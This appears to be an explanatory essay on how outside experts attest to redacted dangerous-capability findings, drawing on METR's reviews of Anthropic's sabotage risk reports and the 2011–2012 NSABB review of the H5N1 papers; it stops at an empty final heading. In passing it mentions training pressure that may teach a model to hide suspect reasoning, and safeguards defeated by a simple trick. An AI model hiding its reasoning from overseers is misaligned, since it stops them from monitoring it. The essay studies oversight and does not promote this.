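# Expert Review of Redacted Dangerous-Capability Findings

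## What a reader cannot check and what a reviewer could attest

Expert review of redacted findings is a way to check a document that its owner will not publish in full. The owner shows the complete text in confidence to one or more outside specialists, who then tell the public whether the removals were justified. Governments, scientists and, since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) developers have used versions of it. The best-known scientific case began in 2011, when a US advisory board read two unpublished papers on the H5N1 bird-flu virus and recommended publishing them without certain details.

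Dangerous-capability findings are results showing that an organism, a method or an AI model could contribute to serious harm, or how close it is to being able to. People can use such results to prevent the harm or, sometimes, to cause it. In AI, these findings often appear in a risk report, which is a developer's published account of the risks its systems pose and the evidence for that assessment. The developer also has its own reasons to be careful with the text, since a bad result can drive away customers or bring in a regulator. A redaction is a passage removed from a public text where a mark or the context shows that something is missing. An attestation is the reviewer's public statement about the withheld material.

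### One sentence and a page of black bars

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help a novice with dangerous laboratory work. The public report gives the outcome in one sentence, "The model did not reach the threshold", followed by a page of blacked-out text and the note "Removed for public safety".

The redactions may cover test questions and answers that would teach a reader something harmful, in which case the developer has been careful. They may also cover a score of 59 per cent against a threshold of 60, or a threshold that the developer raised after seeing the score. They may cover the fact that the testers left the model's safeguards on, so that it refused questions it could have answered. The published sentence is true and the page looks the same in all these cases, so a reader cannot tell caution from concealment.

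The figure of 60 comes from a worked example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. There, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that the model lacks the worrying skill, because science undergraduates reach 60 on a multiple-choice test that is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know whether the developer fixed the threshold before or after the run, how many questions the model answered and which safeguards were active. According to McCaslin and colleagues, developers often leave out basic details of method, and some have published results only for models with the safeguards on.

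Little of that is dangerous to print. Nobody learns a technique from the number of questions or the date someone set a threshold. The standard includes a sample biology question with the pathogen and the procedure removed. Labels in the gaps show what kind of thing is missing and, for long gaps, a rough word count. The sample still includes how difficult the question is relative to the rest of the test. Whether the score is equally harmless depends on what counts as a hazard.

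### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because showing that something is possible can be enough to set a capable person to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among many possible methods, and an expert who names the most worrying one shortens that search.

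In the invented report, the test questions are a data hazard. Disclosing that the model scored within a point of the threshold could be a small attention hazard, since a malicious user would learn which model is worth trying. A developer therefore has an argument for withholding the score, but it is a weak one given how much the public would learn from it.

An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A black bar labelled "public safety" has a little of this effect, so marking redactions honestly reduces security somewhat, but readers still need to know that something was removed.

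Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that secrecy makes accidents more likely, because well-meaning scientists can stumble into a danger nobody told them about, and that it weakens the people who would have to respond to an attack. They are especially wary of secrecy that comes late, because a public dispute over whether to release a result draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. On this argument, withholding a passage is not automatically safe, and a reviewer who confirms only that the passage was hazardous has not assessed the risks of withholding it.

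### Five claims that an attestation might make

For details too sensitive to print, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Much then depends on what the statement covers. "The redactions were justified" could mean any of these:

1. Every removal carries a mark in the public text.
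2. The reason given for each removal is the true kind of reason.
3. The harm avoided outweighs what the public loses.
4. The removed text would not change a reader's view of the conclusions.
5. Nobody left out anything relevant before the redacting began.

To confirm that a public report marks every redaction, a reviewer needs to compare it with the full text. This takes patience but very little expertise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes such an attestation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had both versions of a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and confirmed that the public version shows each redaction where it occurs. METR attested to this because it gives readers some assurance that the rest of the text is intact.

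A reviewer's statement applies only to the version the reviewer saw. For a later Anthropic report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March drafts, and promised to issue another if changes in the public version affected its opinions. A developer could record which text the reviewer had read by publishing a checksum of its unredacted report, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, list checksums among the aids to verification when biological data cannot be shared at all.

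To attest to a developer's stated reason for a redaction, a reviewer must at least read the removed passages and know the subject well enough to recognise what they contain. A biologist, for example, can tell whether a passage describes a laboratory procedure or reports a disappointing score. This still doesn't establish the motive, because a passage can fit the label "public safety" and have been removed for some other reason. Evidence of motive would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from correspondence about the edit or from finding that the developer kept equally hazardous passages that made the model look good.

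To weigh the harm of publishing a passage against the loss from redacting it, a reviewer needs knowledge that isn't in the document. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much the information adds to what is already widely available, and whether it is the hardest missing piece or an easy one. The harm also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. A sophisticated state can probably rediscover an easy result by itself, but publishing it might help many unskilled people past a step they could not have managed alone. The reviewer also has to estimate what the public would have done with the passage. Two honest experts can disagree about the same passage, so an attestation on this point is an opinion, and a reader has to judge the person who gives it.

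A redaction is material if the removed text would change a reader's view of the conclusions. To judge this, the reviewer needs the whole argument and enough of the evidence to see what the conclusions rest on. In the invented report, a score of 59 is material even though the published sentence stays true, because few readers would find it as reassuring as a score of 20. A material redaction can still be appropriate. In its 2025 review, METR found that some removed details about how Anthropic's models differed from one another, including an estimate of the computing power behind one of them, affected its own assessment, but it still thought the removal was appropriate.

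The last claim differs from the others because it concerns relevant information that the developer never put in the report, so no redaction marks its absence. Suppose the developer ran its test three times and wrote up only the lowest score. A reviewer could read the whole unredacted report, compare it with the public version and truthfully attest that the redactions are sound. To rule out unreported runs, the reviewer would also need the test logs, access to the people who ran the tests and some reason to believe that the logs are complete. A developer that expects an outsider to inspect its redactions has a motive to leave an awkward result out of the first draft.

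In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its review would rely on, including that the company had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities could be. METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed one by the time of publication and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of computing power.

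Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to keep suspect thoughts out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer may well have been an honest mistake, but comparing the redacted and unredacted texts would not have caught it.

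A reviewer can list what it asked for and what it received, but it cannot attest to the contents of files it doesn't know exist. The four criteria that METR applies to Anthropic's reports (scope, justification, balance and materiality) all concern redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic shared various facts in private correspondence that do not appear in its report, and that METR did not review whether each of them should have been included.

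### Mixed motives

Many redactions can't be sorted into justified and self-serving ones. A self-serving redaction mainly protects the withholding party from embarrassment, cost or regulation, whatever reason that party gives. Suppose a redacted transcript shows a simple trick defeating the model's safeguards, after which the model works through a dangerous problem step by step. Publishing it would help a malicious user and would also humiliate the company.

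Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle such cases, because the definition doesn't specify whose harm counts. Bostrom's catalogue includes the risk that a competitor learns something useful, the risk to a firm's intellectual property, and an "embarrassment hazard", which covers damage to reputation. A company could therefore correctly call a bad headline an information hazard. Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information "have often served special interests".

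A wish to avoid embarrassment can also be legitimate. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts would be published. A developer that withholds the minutes of an internal argument about risk might fairly say that it wants future arguments to be frank.

Developers can at least label a redaction with more than one reason. One of the five redactions in Anthropic's 2026 report bore the reason "public safety", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". For the embarrassing transcript, a reviewer could ask whether the hazard alone would justify the removal, and whether the hazardous details can be separated from the embarrassing ones. Usually they can, to some extent. The developer could withhold the transcript and still report that a simple trick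 defeated the safeguards and how many attempts it took.

### Clearance and contract

A vetted reviewer, an outside expert given access to withheld material, may hold a government clearance or may have signed a confidentiality agreement with a company. These two arrangements put reviewers in very different positions when they speak about the material.

In the United States, a government agency investigates whether a person can be trusted with classified information and grants a clearance if the result is favourable. Clearance is only the first of three requirements for access, according to an official briefing booklet excerpted by The Black Vault, a website devoted to government records. The nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, is made with the United States itself, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). People who sign the edition issued by the General Services Administration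 (GSA, 2023) acknowledge that they can lose their clearance or job for a breach and that unauthorised disclosure may be a federal crime.

A company that admits a reviewer usually drafts the confidentiality agreement between them. A reviewer who breaks this contract risks a lawsuit and very likely won't be invited back. The agreement may also provide for publication review, which lets the company read the reviewer's text before publication and sometimes change or block it. METR accepted such a review by Anthropic in 2025 under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR describes an informal understanding that the company would check for leaks of confidential information but would not approve conclusions about safety.

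Neither route guarantees a competent and independent reviewer. A clearance investigation assesses whether someone can keep secrets, so someone who knows no virology, or who depends on the agency whose secrets are in question, can still pass. The contract may admit a specialist with the right expertise who also wants to be hired again. Under either arrangement, a reviewer who finds a self-serving redaction cannot quote the redacted text, but can decline to attest or, if the terms of access allow it, object in general terms.

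## The H5N1 papers in 2011: a board recommends redaction

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts with security clearances, read the two H5N1 papers. The US government had asked it how much of them the public should see.

### The board and its powers

The NSABB advises the government on dual-use research, meaning legitimate biology that someone could misuse to threaten public health or national security. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *NSABB Charter* (2012), the Secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and chooses the chair. Members serve as individual experts and cannot be full-time federal employees. All hold security clearances of Secret or higher. The Secretary signed this charter a few months after the review, but an earlier edition set the same rules for appointments and clearances.

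The 2012 charter lists about two dozen fields that members may come from, including virology, plant health, law enforcement, intelligence and scientific publishing. The acting chair at the time, Paul Keim, was a microbial geneticist. His colleagues included a retired judge, an employee of GE Healthcare and several professors of microbiology.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, provided the board's staff and had funded both of the H5N1 studies under review. Under the charter, an NIH employee approves or calls every meeting and prepares the agenda. The funding came through NIH's infectious-disease institute, whose director, Anthony Fauci, sat on the board without a vote.

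*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a later policy history, notes that the board had no legal authority to control publication or require changes. NIH called the recommendations "non-binding" in its press statement, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. Still, a laboratory that depends on government grants might find such a request hard to refuse.

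### What the two papers reported

H5N1 seldom infects people but is very dangerous when it does. By February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 584 human cases in 15 countries and 345 deaths, according to AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012). The virus had rarely passed from one person to another, and scientists did not know whether it could ever become able to spread between mammals.

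Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led separate teams that produced modified H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets. Relatively few genetic changes were enough. Researchers use ferrets because influenza in ferrets resembles the human disease in some respects, but the experiments could not show whether the viruses would spread between people or how likely such genetic changes were in nature.

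In Bostrom's terms, the papers contained both an idea hazard, the news that this could be done, and a data hazard, the particular mutations and methods. The idea was already public by the time the board met, so the board could realistically protect only the data. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts that Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes in its account of the uproar that followed.

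### From the journals to the December recommendation

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The journals and their peer reviewers recognised that the experiments could be misused. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that the manuscripts reached the White House National Security Staff, which took its concerns to the health department, and that the department then asked the board for advice. The government wanted the board to assess how someone might misuse the work, weigh the risks and benefits of communicating it, and recommend what to do.

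The board's members read the complete manuscripts and set up an H5N1 working group. By Ehrlich's account, the group and the full board together spent "hundreds of hours" on the papers. They discussed how easily someone could repeat the work, who could do it, and what facilities it would take. *The NSABB recommendations* (Keim, 2012) reports that they also heard from specialists in influenza and public health and followed procedures the board had already drawn up for such research.

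The board did all of this in private, and its members swore to keep it confidential. Ehrlich says this was for biosecurity and because the authors and publishers did not want the papers to come out early. The manuscripts were unpublished science, not government secrets, so confidentiality protected an ordinary interest in publishing first as well as the public's safety.

An NIH official, Amy Patterson, in *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), dates the recommendation to November. NIH announced it on 20 December. The science writer Carl Zimmer, in *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill*, printed the full text the same day. The board wanted the journals to:

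- publish the conclusions of both papers;
- withhold the experimental details and the mutation data that would let someone replicate the work;
- add text on the goals of the research, its possible benefits for public health, and the safety and security measures in the laboratories.

The board also promised to explain its reasoning in a statement that the journals could print. The health department accepted the advice and sent it to the authors and editors.

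### The reasons in the board's statement

Six weeks later, the board explained its recommendation in *Adaptations of avian flu virus are a cause for concern* (2012), which appeared in both *Science* and *Nature* under the names of 22 board members. The article served as the board's attestation about the withheld details.

The members wrote that they were unanimous. They feared that the full papers would help "some person, organization, or government" to make a similar virus for harmful purposes, and they judged the possible harm to be of "unusually high magnitude". If H5N1 became able to spread between people and stayed as deadly as it was, it could cause a severe pandemic. They accepted that the world benefited from knowing the danger was real, because governments could prepare for it. They concluded that publishing the basic result without the methods would preserve most of that benefit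 at the least risk.

The board called its recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and acknowledged that setting the precedent could do harm. It also admitted that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of unknown people and on how well the public could be protected. The statement contains no estimate of how likely misuse was or how much time the details would save a capable laboratory. Readers can follow the board's reasoning, but they have to trust its judgement of how much each consideration mattered.

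Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, objected to the recommendations. He told Zimmer that they had "no scientific basis", because mutations that help a virus spread among ferrets may not help it spread among humans. He also thought that leaving out a paper's methods defeats the purpose of publishing, which is to let others repeat and extend the work. The board had a fair reply to the first objection. Nobody could show that the mutations would work in humans, but nobody could rule it out, and a mistake could be catastrophic. As for the second, the board knew that redaction would make the work harder to repeat and extend, and it accepted that drawback.

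The board had trouble defending itself in public. Ehrlich describes leaks, some inaccurate, and commentary by people who would not have read the manuscripts. Members could not correct any of it without breaking their promise of confidentiality, and she believes the board's credibility suffered. A reviewer who can publish one carefully worded statement but cannot answer follow-up questions is in a weak position once a dispute begins.

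### Who wanted the secrecy

Neither team had asked for redaction. Fouchier intended to publish the details openly, and Kawaoka later said that he had explained to other experts why he and Fouchier thought the results should be shared. Both teams agreed in December to redact their papers, but only after the board had advised it. Scientists earn credit for methods and data that others can use, so redaction would have reduced the credit they received.

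The H5N1 authors wanted the passages in print, so there was little reason to suspect them of using public safety as a pretext. A developer that redacts its own risk report is in nearly the opposite position, because it may benefit from withholding the information. Another difference is that the board decided what to remove, whereas a reviewer of a developer's report usually judges removals the developer has already made.

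The authors also served as a check on the board. They knew exactly what it wanted to withhold and had good reason to object if the case for withholding was weak. When a company redacts its own findings, most of the people who know the contents work for the company, so an outside reviewer may be the only informed person with any reason to object.

NIH, which hosted the board, had interests of its own. Ehrlich argues that an agency that funds research has a conflict of interest when someone proposes to restrict it, because the agency has a stake in seeing the results published. On that view, the board's advice went against NIH's interest, which makes the advice somewhat more believable. But NIH also faced angry questions about why it had paid for such experiments, and a show of caution could have helped it answer them. The text that the board wanted to add could have helped too, because the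 redacted papers would have said more about the benefits and safety precautions while giving less detail about the experiments.

### The missing scheme for controlled access

Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the withheld details to look for the same mutations in wild viruses and give earlier warning of a dangerous strain. Vaccine developers might use them as well. If the journals deleted the details for all readers, much of the benefit that the board had weighed against the risk would disappear. The plan therefore needed controlled access, a way to give the details only to people with a legitimate need for them. NIH announced on 20 December that the government was working on such a system.

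*Nature* and *Science* both agreed in principle to redact the papers on the condition that a mechanism existed for sharing the missing information, according to Declan Butler, in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The editors of *Science* asked for a "written, transparent plan" to supply it to all responsible scientists who requested it for legitimate public-health work.

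Nobody managed to build a system for sharing the redacted data with selected scientists. The first difficulty was deciding who qualified. NIH spoke of people with a legitimate need connected to important public-health goals, which is a narrower group than every responsible scientist who asks. Sharing the data widely would make a leak likely, so the redaction would protect very little, while sharing it narrowly would exclude people who could have used it, including the newcomers who, in Racaniello's view, often do the best experiments. Someone also had to decide for laboratories in many countries and take the blame for mistakes. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Kenneth Berns, a geneticist on the board, said there was no good international mechanism and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

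The law was another obstacle. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), written that March, still described a controlled-access mechanism as a pressing need and attributed many of the difficulties to legal issues. By then, according to Ehrlich, the Dutch government had invoked European export-control law. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reported that the government was also examining whether export controls could block publication of Fouchier's paper. If such controls applied, sending the withheld pages from Rotterdam to a laboratory in Indonesia might have required a licence. In the United States, the board's charter opens its records to public inspection, subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency holding the full papers for distribution would presumably have needed a legal ground for refusing requests from anyone else.

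There was very little time to solve these problems, because the papers had been on course for publication in mid-March 2012, less than three months after the announcement. On 20 January, 39 influenza researchers, including the two lead authors, declared a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The journals held the papers back while the WHO arranged a meeting.

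### The Geneva consultation of February 2012

WHO invited 22 people to Geneva for 16 and 17 February. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers and heard the researchers summarise their work. Because they had both versions, they could judge how dangerous the details were and what redacting them would accomplish.

The participants doubted that redaction would accomplish much. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing without great difficulty. If experts can fill in a redaction, it mostly keeps information from people who lack the skill to use it. The board's statement does not discuss this possibility. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University who was not on the list of participants, told Butler that restricting the papers would gain little because many influenza researchers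 had already seen them.

The group then considered the practical questions that any access scheme would raise, such as who would run it and how recipients would keep the details confidential. It concluded that nobody could set up such a scheme quickly, given the complexity of national and international law, and that redaction was therefore "not viable" for these two papers. From a public-health perspective, it preferred full disclosure, but it first asked for a plan to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. It also extended the pause on experiments.

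The immediate effect was more secrecy than the board had recommended, because neither version would appear yet. Keim, who attended, said he was disappointed. He told CIDRAP News for *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) that he had hoped quick publication of the redacted papers would persuade policy makers to strengthen their defences against influenza.

Keim and Fauci were the only participants who did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Fauci's position is a little surprising for a funder, but the US government had by then adopted the board's advice as its own policy. However, Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, said the participants agreed unanimously that no access scheme could be ready soon.

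Critics objected to who was in the room. The list of participants, which the blog Avian Flu Diary (2012) reposted, shows how heavily the meeting drew on people who work on influenza or had a part in these papers:

| Role | Participants |
|---|---|
| WHO influenza centres and reference laboratory | 7 |
| Health ministries and national institutes (Indonesia, Vietnam, the Netherlands, France) | 7 |
| The two lead authors and the head of Fouchier's institute | 3 |
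| Editors from *Nature* and *Science* | 2 |
| The funder (Fauci) | 1 |
| The NSABB (Keim) | 1 |
| Ethics and health law | 1 |

Apart from Keim, nobody on the list held a post in security or law enforcement. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Group Keeps Lid On Bird Flu Lab Results* (2012) described the group as "various interested parties". Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the number of scientists and WHO's wish to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples both tilted the meeting against restrictions. He said that society should decide how safe is safe enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race". Fouchier himself told AFP that the group had been influenza experts and that a wider consultation was needed.

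Fukuda defended the selection by saying that WHO had chosen people who had some role in the research or in supplying the original viruses, or who might help put a solution into practice. He also said that the meeting was never meant to be a broad debate about research versus security. That is a reasonable way to choose participants for a technical meeting, but it limits which conclusions the meeting can support. The finding that controlled access was not feasible is well supported, since both dissenters agreed with it and the board's later report described the same gap. Influenza specialists were also the right people to judge whether the mutation data would help surveillance. The preference for full publication is less well supported, because it depends partly on how likely someone was to misuse the papers, and the meeting had neither the participants nor the agenda to assess that.

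At the Geneva meeting, Fouchier and Kawaoka presented additional unpublished data and clarified parts of their results, giving information the board had lacked in the autumn. They then revised their manuscripts. In March the government asked the board to review the new versions, and this time the board recommended publishing both.

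## The H5N1 papers in 2012: the reversal and the charge of a slanted agenda

The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. In the autumn, its members had agreed unanimously that the journals should leave out the details of both experiments. According to the NSABB's published findings, they now voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. They also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, once he had clarified some scientific points. 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) gave the second vote as 18 to 6, but only 18 members had a vote.

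### What had changed since the autumn

The government asked the board whether the authors should communicate their results and, if so, how much. Members read the new manuscripts and questioned the authors in person. The board also received unpublished data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in the wild, and heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials.

The field data made the papers look more useful. Most members concluded that knowing the specific mutations might improve monitoring of wild viruses and help governments decide which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect people where the virus was common.

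The majority still did not want Fouchier to add anything that would let someone construct a virus both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread through the air between mammals. It expected other findings "in the very near future" that only certain researchers and health officials should see. Both sides urged the government to set up a controlled-access scheme for such findings.

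Kawaoka's paper was the easier of the two. Keim, the acting chair, explained why to senators on 26 April at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (*Biological Security*, 2012). Kawaoka had worked with a milder influenza strain, whereas Fouchier had started from the dangerous wild virus and changed its ability to spread directly.

### "Immediately and directly enabling"

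The board published the minority's reasoning as well as the majority's. The two groups disagreed most over whether the revised Fouchier paper was "immediately and directly enabling", meaning that a malicious reader could soon use it to do harm.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the data soon? | Apparently not, as the paper stood | Yes |
| What could the modified viruses do? | They did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets | They spread between ferrets and appeared as pathogenic as the original strain |
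| Would the data help public health? | They might improve surveillance and preparedness | Probably not soon, and they might distract from more important natural mutations |

In the second row, people who had read the same pages and questioned the same author gave opposite answers about what a virus does. Testimony at the Senate hearing suggests how that could happen. Fauci said that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people believed. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and opposed publication, said that the engineered virus, like natural H5N1, killed ferrets when researchers put it directly into their windpipes. He had seen no public evidence that it would be milder in humans. Both ferret results can be true of one virus, and an expert has to decide which matters more for people. Keim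 added that the teams had used rather few ferrets, so some of the data were not definitive.

An attestation usually contains one verdict. "The board reviewed the paper and recommends publication" would have been true, but it would have hidden that a third of the voters thought the paper dangerous. A vote count helps, but readers also need each side's reasons. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, reported the 12-to-6 vote and explained that the data did not appear to enable direct misuse, but he did not mention that six members believed the opposite about Fouchier's paper.

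A small panel can miss this kind of disagreement by chance. If the government had consulted one of the 18 voters at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of hearing that the paper should stay unpublished. Of the 816 possible three-member panels drawn from the 18, 220 would have unanimously favoured publication and 200 would have had a majority against it. Real panels are not chosen at random, and their members persuade one another. Still, when two or three reviewers agree that a redaction was justified or unnecessary, readers should be slow to assume that other experts would agree.

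Keim told the senators that the split vote was "highly significant" and showed that the board still saw great potential for misuse in experiments of this type. He said that most members had voted to publish but were still troubled by the research.

### Osterholm's letter and the NIH reply

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, directed an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. On 12 April he wrote to NIH's Amy Patterson, through whom the board reported to the government, and copied the letter to the other members. His centre publishes CIDRAP News, which gives the most detailed account of the letter but is an interested party. According to its article *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Osterholm wrote that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting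 a sinister motive, but he thought officials had wanted a way out of a difficult situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits.

Patterson's answer, dated 25 April, appears in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous scientific discussion. She also thought Osterholm had misunderstood the board's task, because he wrote as though it had been reconsidering its old recommendation when it was judging new manuscripts. The board's written instructions support her on that point.

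#### The speakers

Osterholm objected that the people who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research and would be affected by the board's decision. Patterson replied that the board's own members were experts chosen to give impartial advice, and that they had discussed the matter at length.

Keim was more forthcoming when asked about the letter at the hearing. He said he thought the witness list was indeed biased. The main speakers were the two authors, who wanted to publish their work in prestigious journals. A third researcher, who collaborated with both teams, spoke about using the mutation data for surveillance. Keim did not think this had damaged the review, because scientists examine each other's claims for a living and the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

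That is a good defence of how the board handled the evidence it heard, but it does not cover evidence that nobody presented. Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012), a blog post that reproduces part of the letter, includes a comment from an unnamed influenza virologist whose views Osterholm said the board should have heard. The virologist thought that only a handful of laboratories could carry out the ferret experiments, but that many could make the viruses quickly and cheaply once the mutations were public. The participants in Geneva had taken nearly the opposite view, that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details anyway. The virologist had no firm opinion on what the policy should be and complained mainly of a "rush to judgment". The board would have benefited from hearing the two views debated.

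The surveillance claim had a similar weakness. Osterholm wrote that nobody from the front line of H5N1 control in animals had spoken at the meeting, and that officials at two international agencies for food and animal health had told him the data would change little without major new resources. Patterson pointed out that a US Department of Agriculture official and a senior WHO official had taken part. Their presence shows that the meeting had some surveillance expertise, but Osterholm's complaint was that it hadn't heard from people who did the daily work in the affected countries.

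This gap mattered because the majority saw better surveillance as one of the main benefits of publishing. Inglesby told the senators that surveillance laboratories analysed very few virus sequences in real time, and that officials would cull an infected flock regardless of the virus's mutations. Fauci replied that research often pays off gradually. Inglesby agreed, but said that supporters of publication had claimed an urgent practical benefit and that he had not seen a compelling case for one.

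Osterholm and Patterson also disagreed on the facts. He wrote that he had personally tried to have senior influenza researchers included and that nobody invited them. She wrote that members had received a draft agenda on 21 March, that her staff had searched their email and found no comments from him on it, and that NIH had received no names. Perhaps he had raised the matter in conversation, or with someone else. He declined to comment when her letter came out, and outsiders could not settle the question. Patterson has the stronger case on the agenda itself, since Osterholm apparently had eight days to object in writing and did not.

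#### The missing option

In December the members could vote for redaction. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that by March officials had "essentially" removed that option, leaving the members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The board's instructions still formally allowed a wider choice, because they called for a judgment on the extent to which the authors should communicate the results. But redaction required a way to give legitimate researchers the missing details, and participants at the Geneva meeting had concluded that nobody could set one up quickly. Patterson wrote that efforts to develop one were continuing.

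Osterholm was therefore right about the choice the members faced, though NIH had a practical reason for narrowing it. The narrowing makes the 12 votes harder to interpret, because a member who preferred redaction might have voted to publish only to avoid suppressing the whole paper. The majority did state that the data were not immediately enabling, so avoiding suppression was not their only reason. But the count alone does not show how many members would still have withheld something if redaction had been an option.

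Osterholm also complained that the meeting had "kicked the can down the road". Fouchier had told the members about a further, unpublished result that seemed likely to raise the same problem again. Patterson answered that Osterholm was confusing the board's narrow task of reviewing two manuscripts with a larger question that the government was addressing separately. The board's instructions did cover only the two manuscripts, but the government still had no controlled-access scheme to offer for the next paper.

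#### The classified briefing

Osterholm, who had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, called this one of the most incomplete and useless classified briefings he had ever attended. He said it left out, among other things, the risk that researchers would repeat the experiments without proper precautions. Patterson, who could not discuss the contents, replied that the briefers came from several agencies and had answered questions thoughtfully, and that many members had told her they found the session "thorough and helpful". Fauci told the senators that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know.

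Keim's testimony makes the members' approval less reassuring. He told the Senate committee that most of them were academic scientists who had to take the briefers' assessment "on faith". The briefers spoke at the Secret level, then explained that the supporting information was classified higher. They were confident that publication carried minimal risk and that refusing to publish would have serious political consequences, including harm to fragile international agreements on influenza. Keim believed the briefing greatly influenced the members' decisions.

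The vetted reviewers had been given the full manuscripts because the public could not read them, but to judge the likelihood of misuse they relied on a summary whose evidence was withheld from them as well. They could say that the session was clear and the briefers helpful, but they had no way to know whether the assessment was right. The published findings list the briefing among the things the board would consider but do not show how much it influenced anyone. In mid-April Maher reported Osterholm's view that it had influenced many members, and Keim confirmed this at the hearing ten days later.

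### The sponsor and the board

NIH had funded both experiments, and its staff had planned the meeting. On 30 December 2011, ten days after NIH announced the board's first recommendation, NIH leaders Fauci and Collins and a colleague published an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* titled "A flu virus risk worth taking", as Wain-Hobson recalls in *Chilled Virology*. After the Geneva meeting, Fauci called on the board to rethink its decision in light of the new data, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*.

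None of this proves that NIH decided the outcome, and in the autumn the board had gone against the agency's interest as a funder. Keim told the senators that the board was independent of the funding agencies and of the small community of influenza researchers, and its members were free to vote as they liked. NIH's influence as sponsor came from setting the question, the speakers and the roughly six hours available to hear them. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked whether the board might help the White House review other research, Keim answered, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do", and added that it did nothing else. The answer got a laugh, but it was fair, because the board could not take up a case or arrange a hearing by itself.

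Osterholm had mixed interests too. He directed one of five influenza research centres that NIH supported, and his complaint is more credible because he was criticising an agency that helped to fund his work. But he had also just lost a vote, which tends to make people more alert to faults in the procedure. Susan Ehrlich, who told *Science*'s news service that his letter made "very valid points", had also been on the losing side. The strongest support for the charge of bias therefore comes from Keim, who defended the board's decision but conceded the point about the witnesses.

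### What outsiders could check

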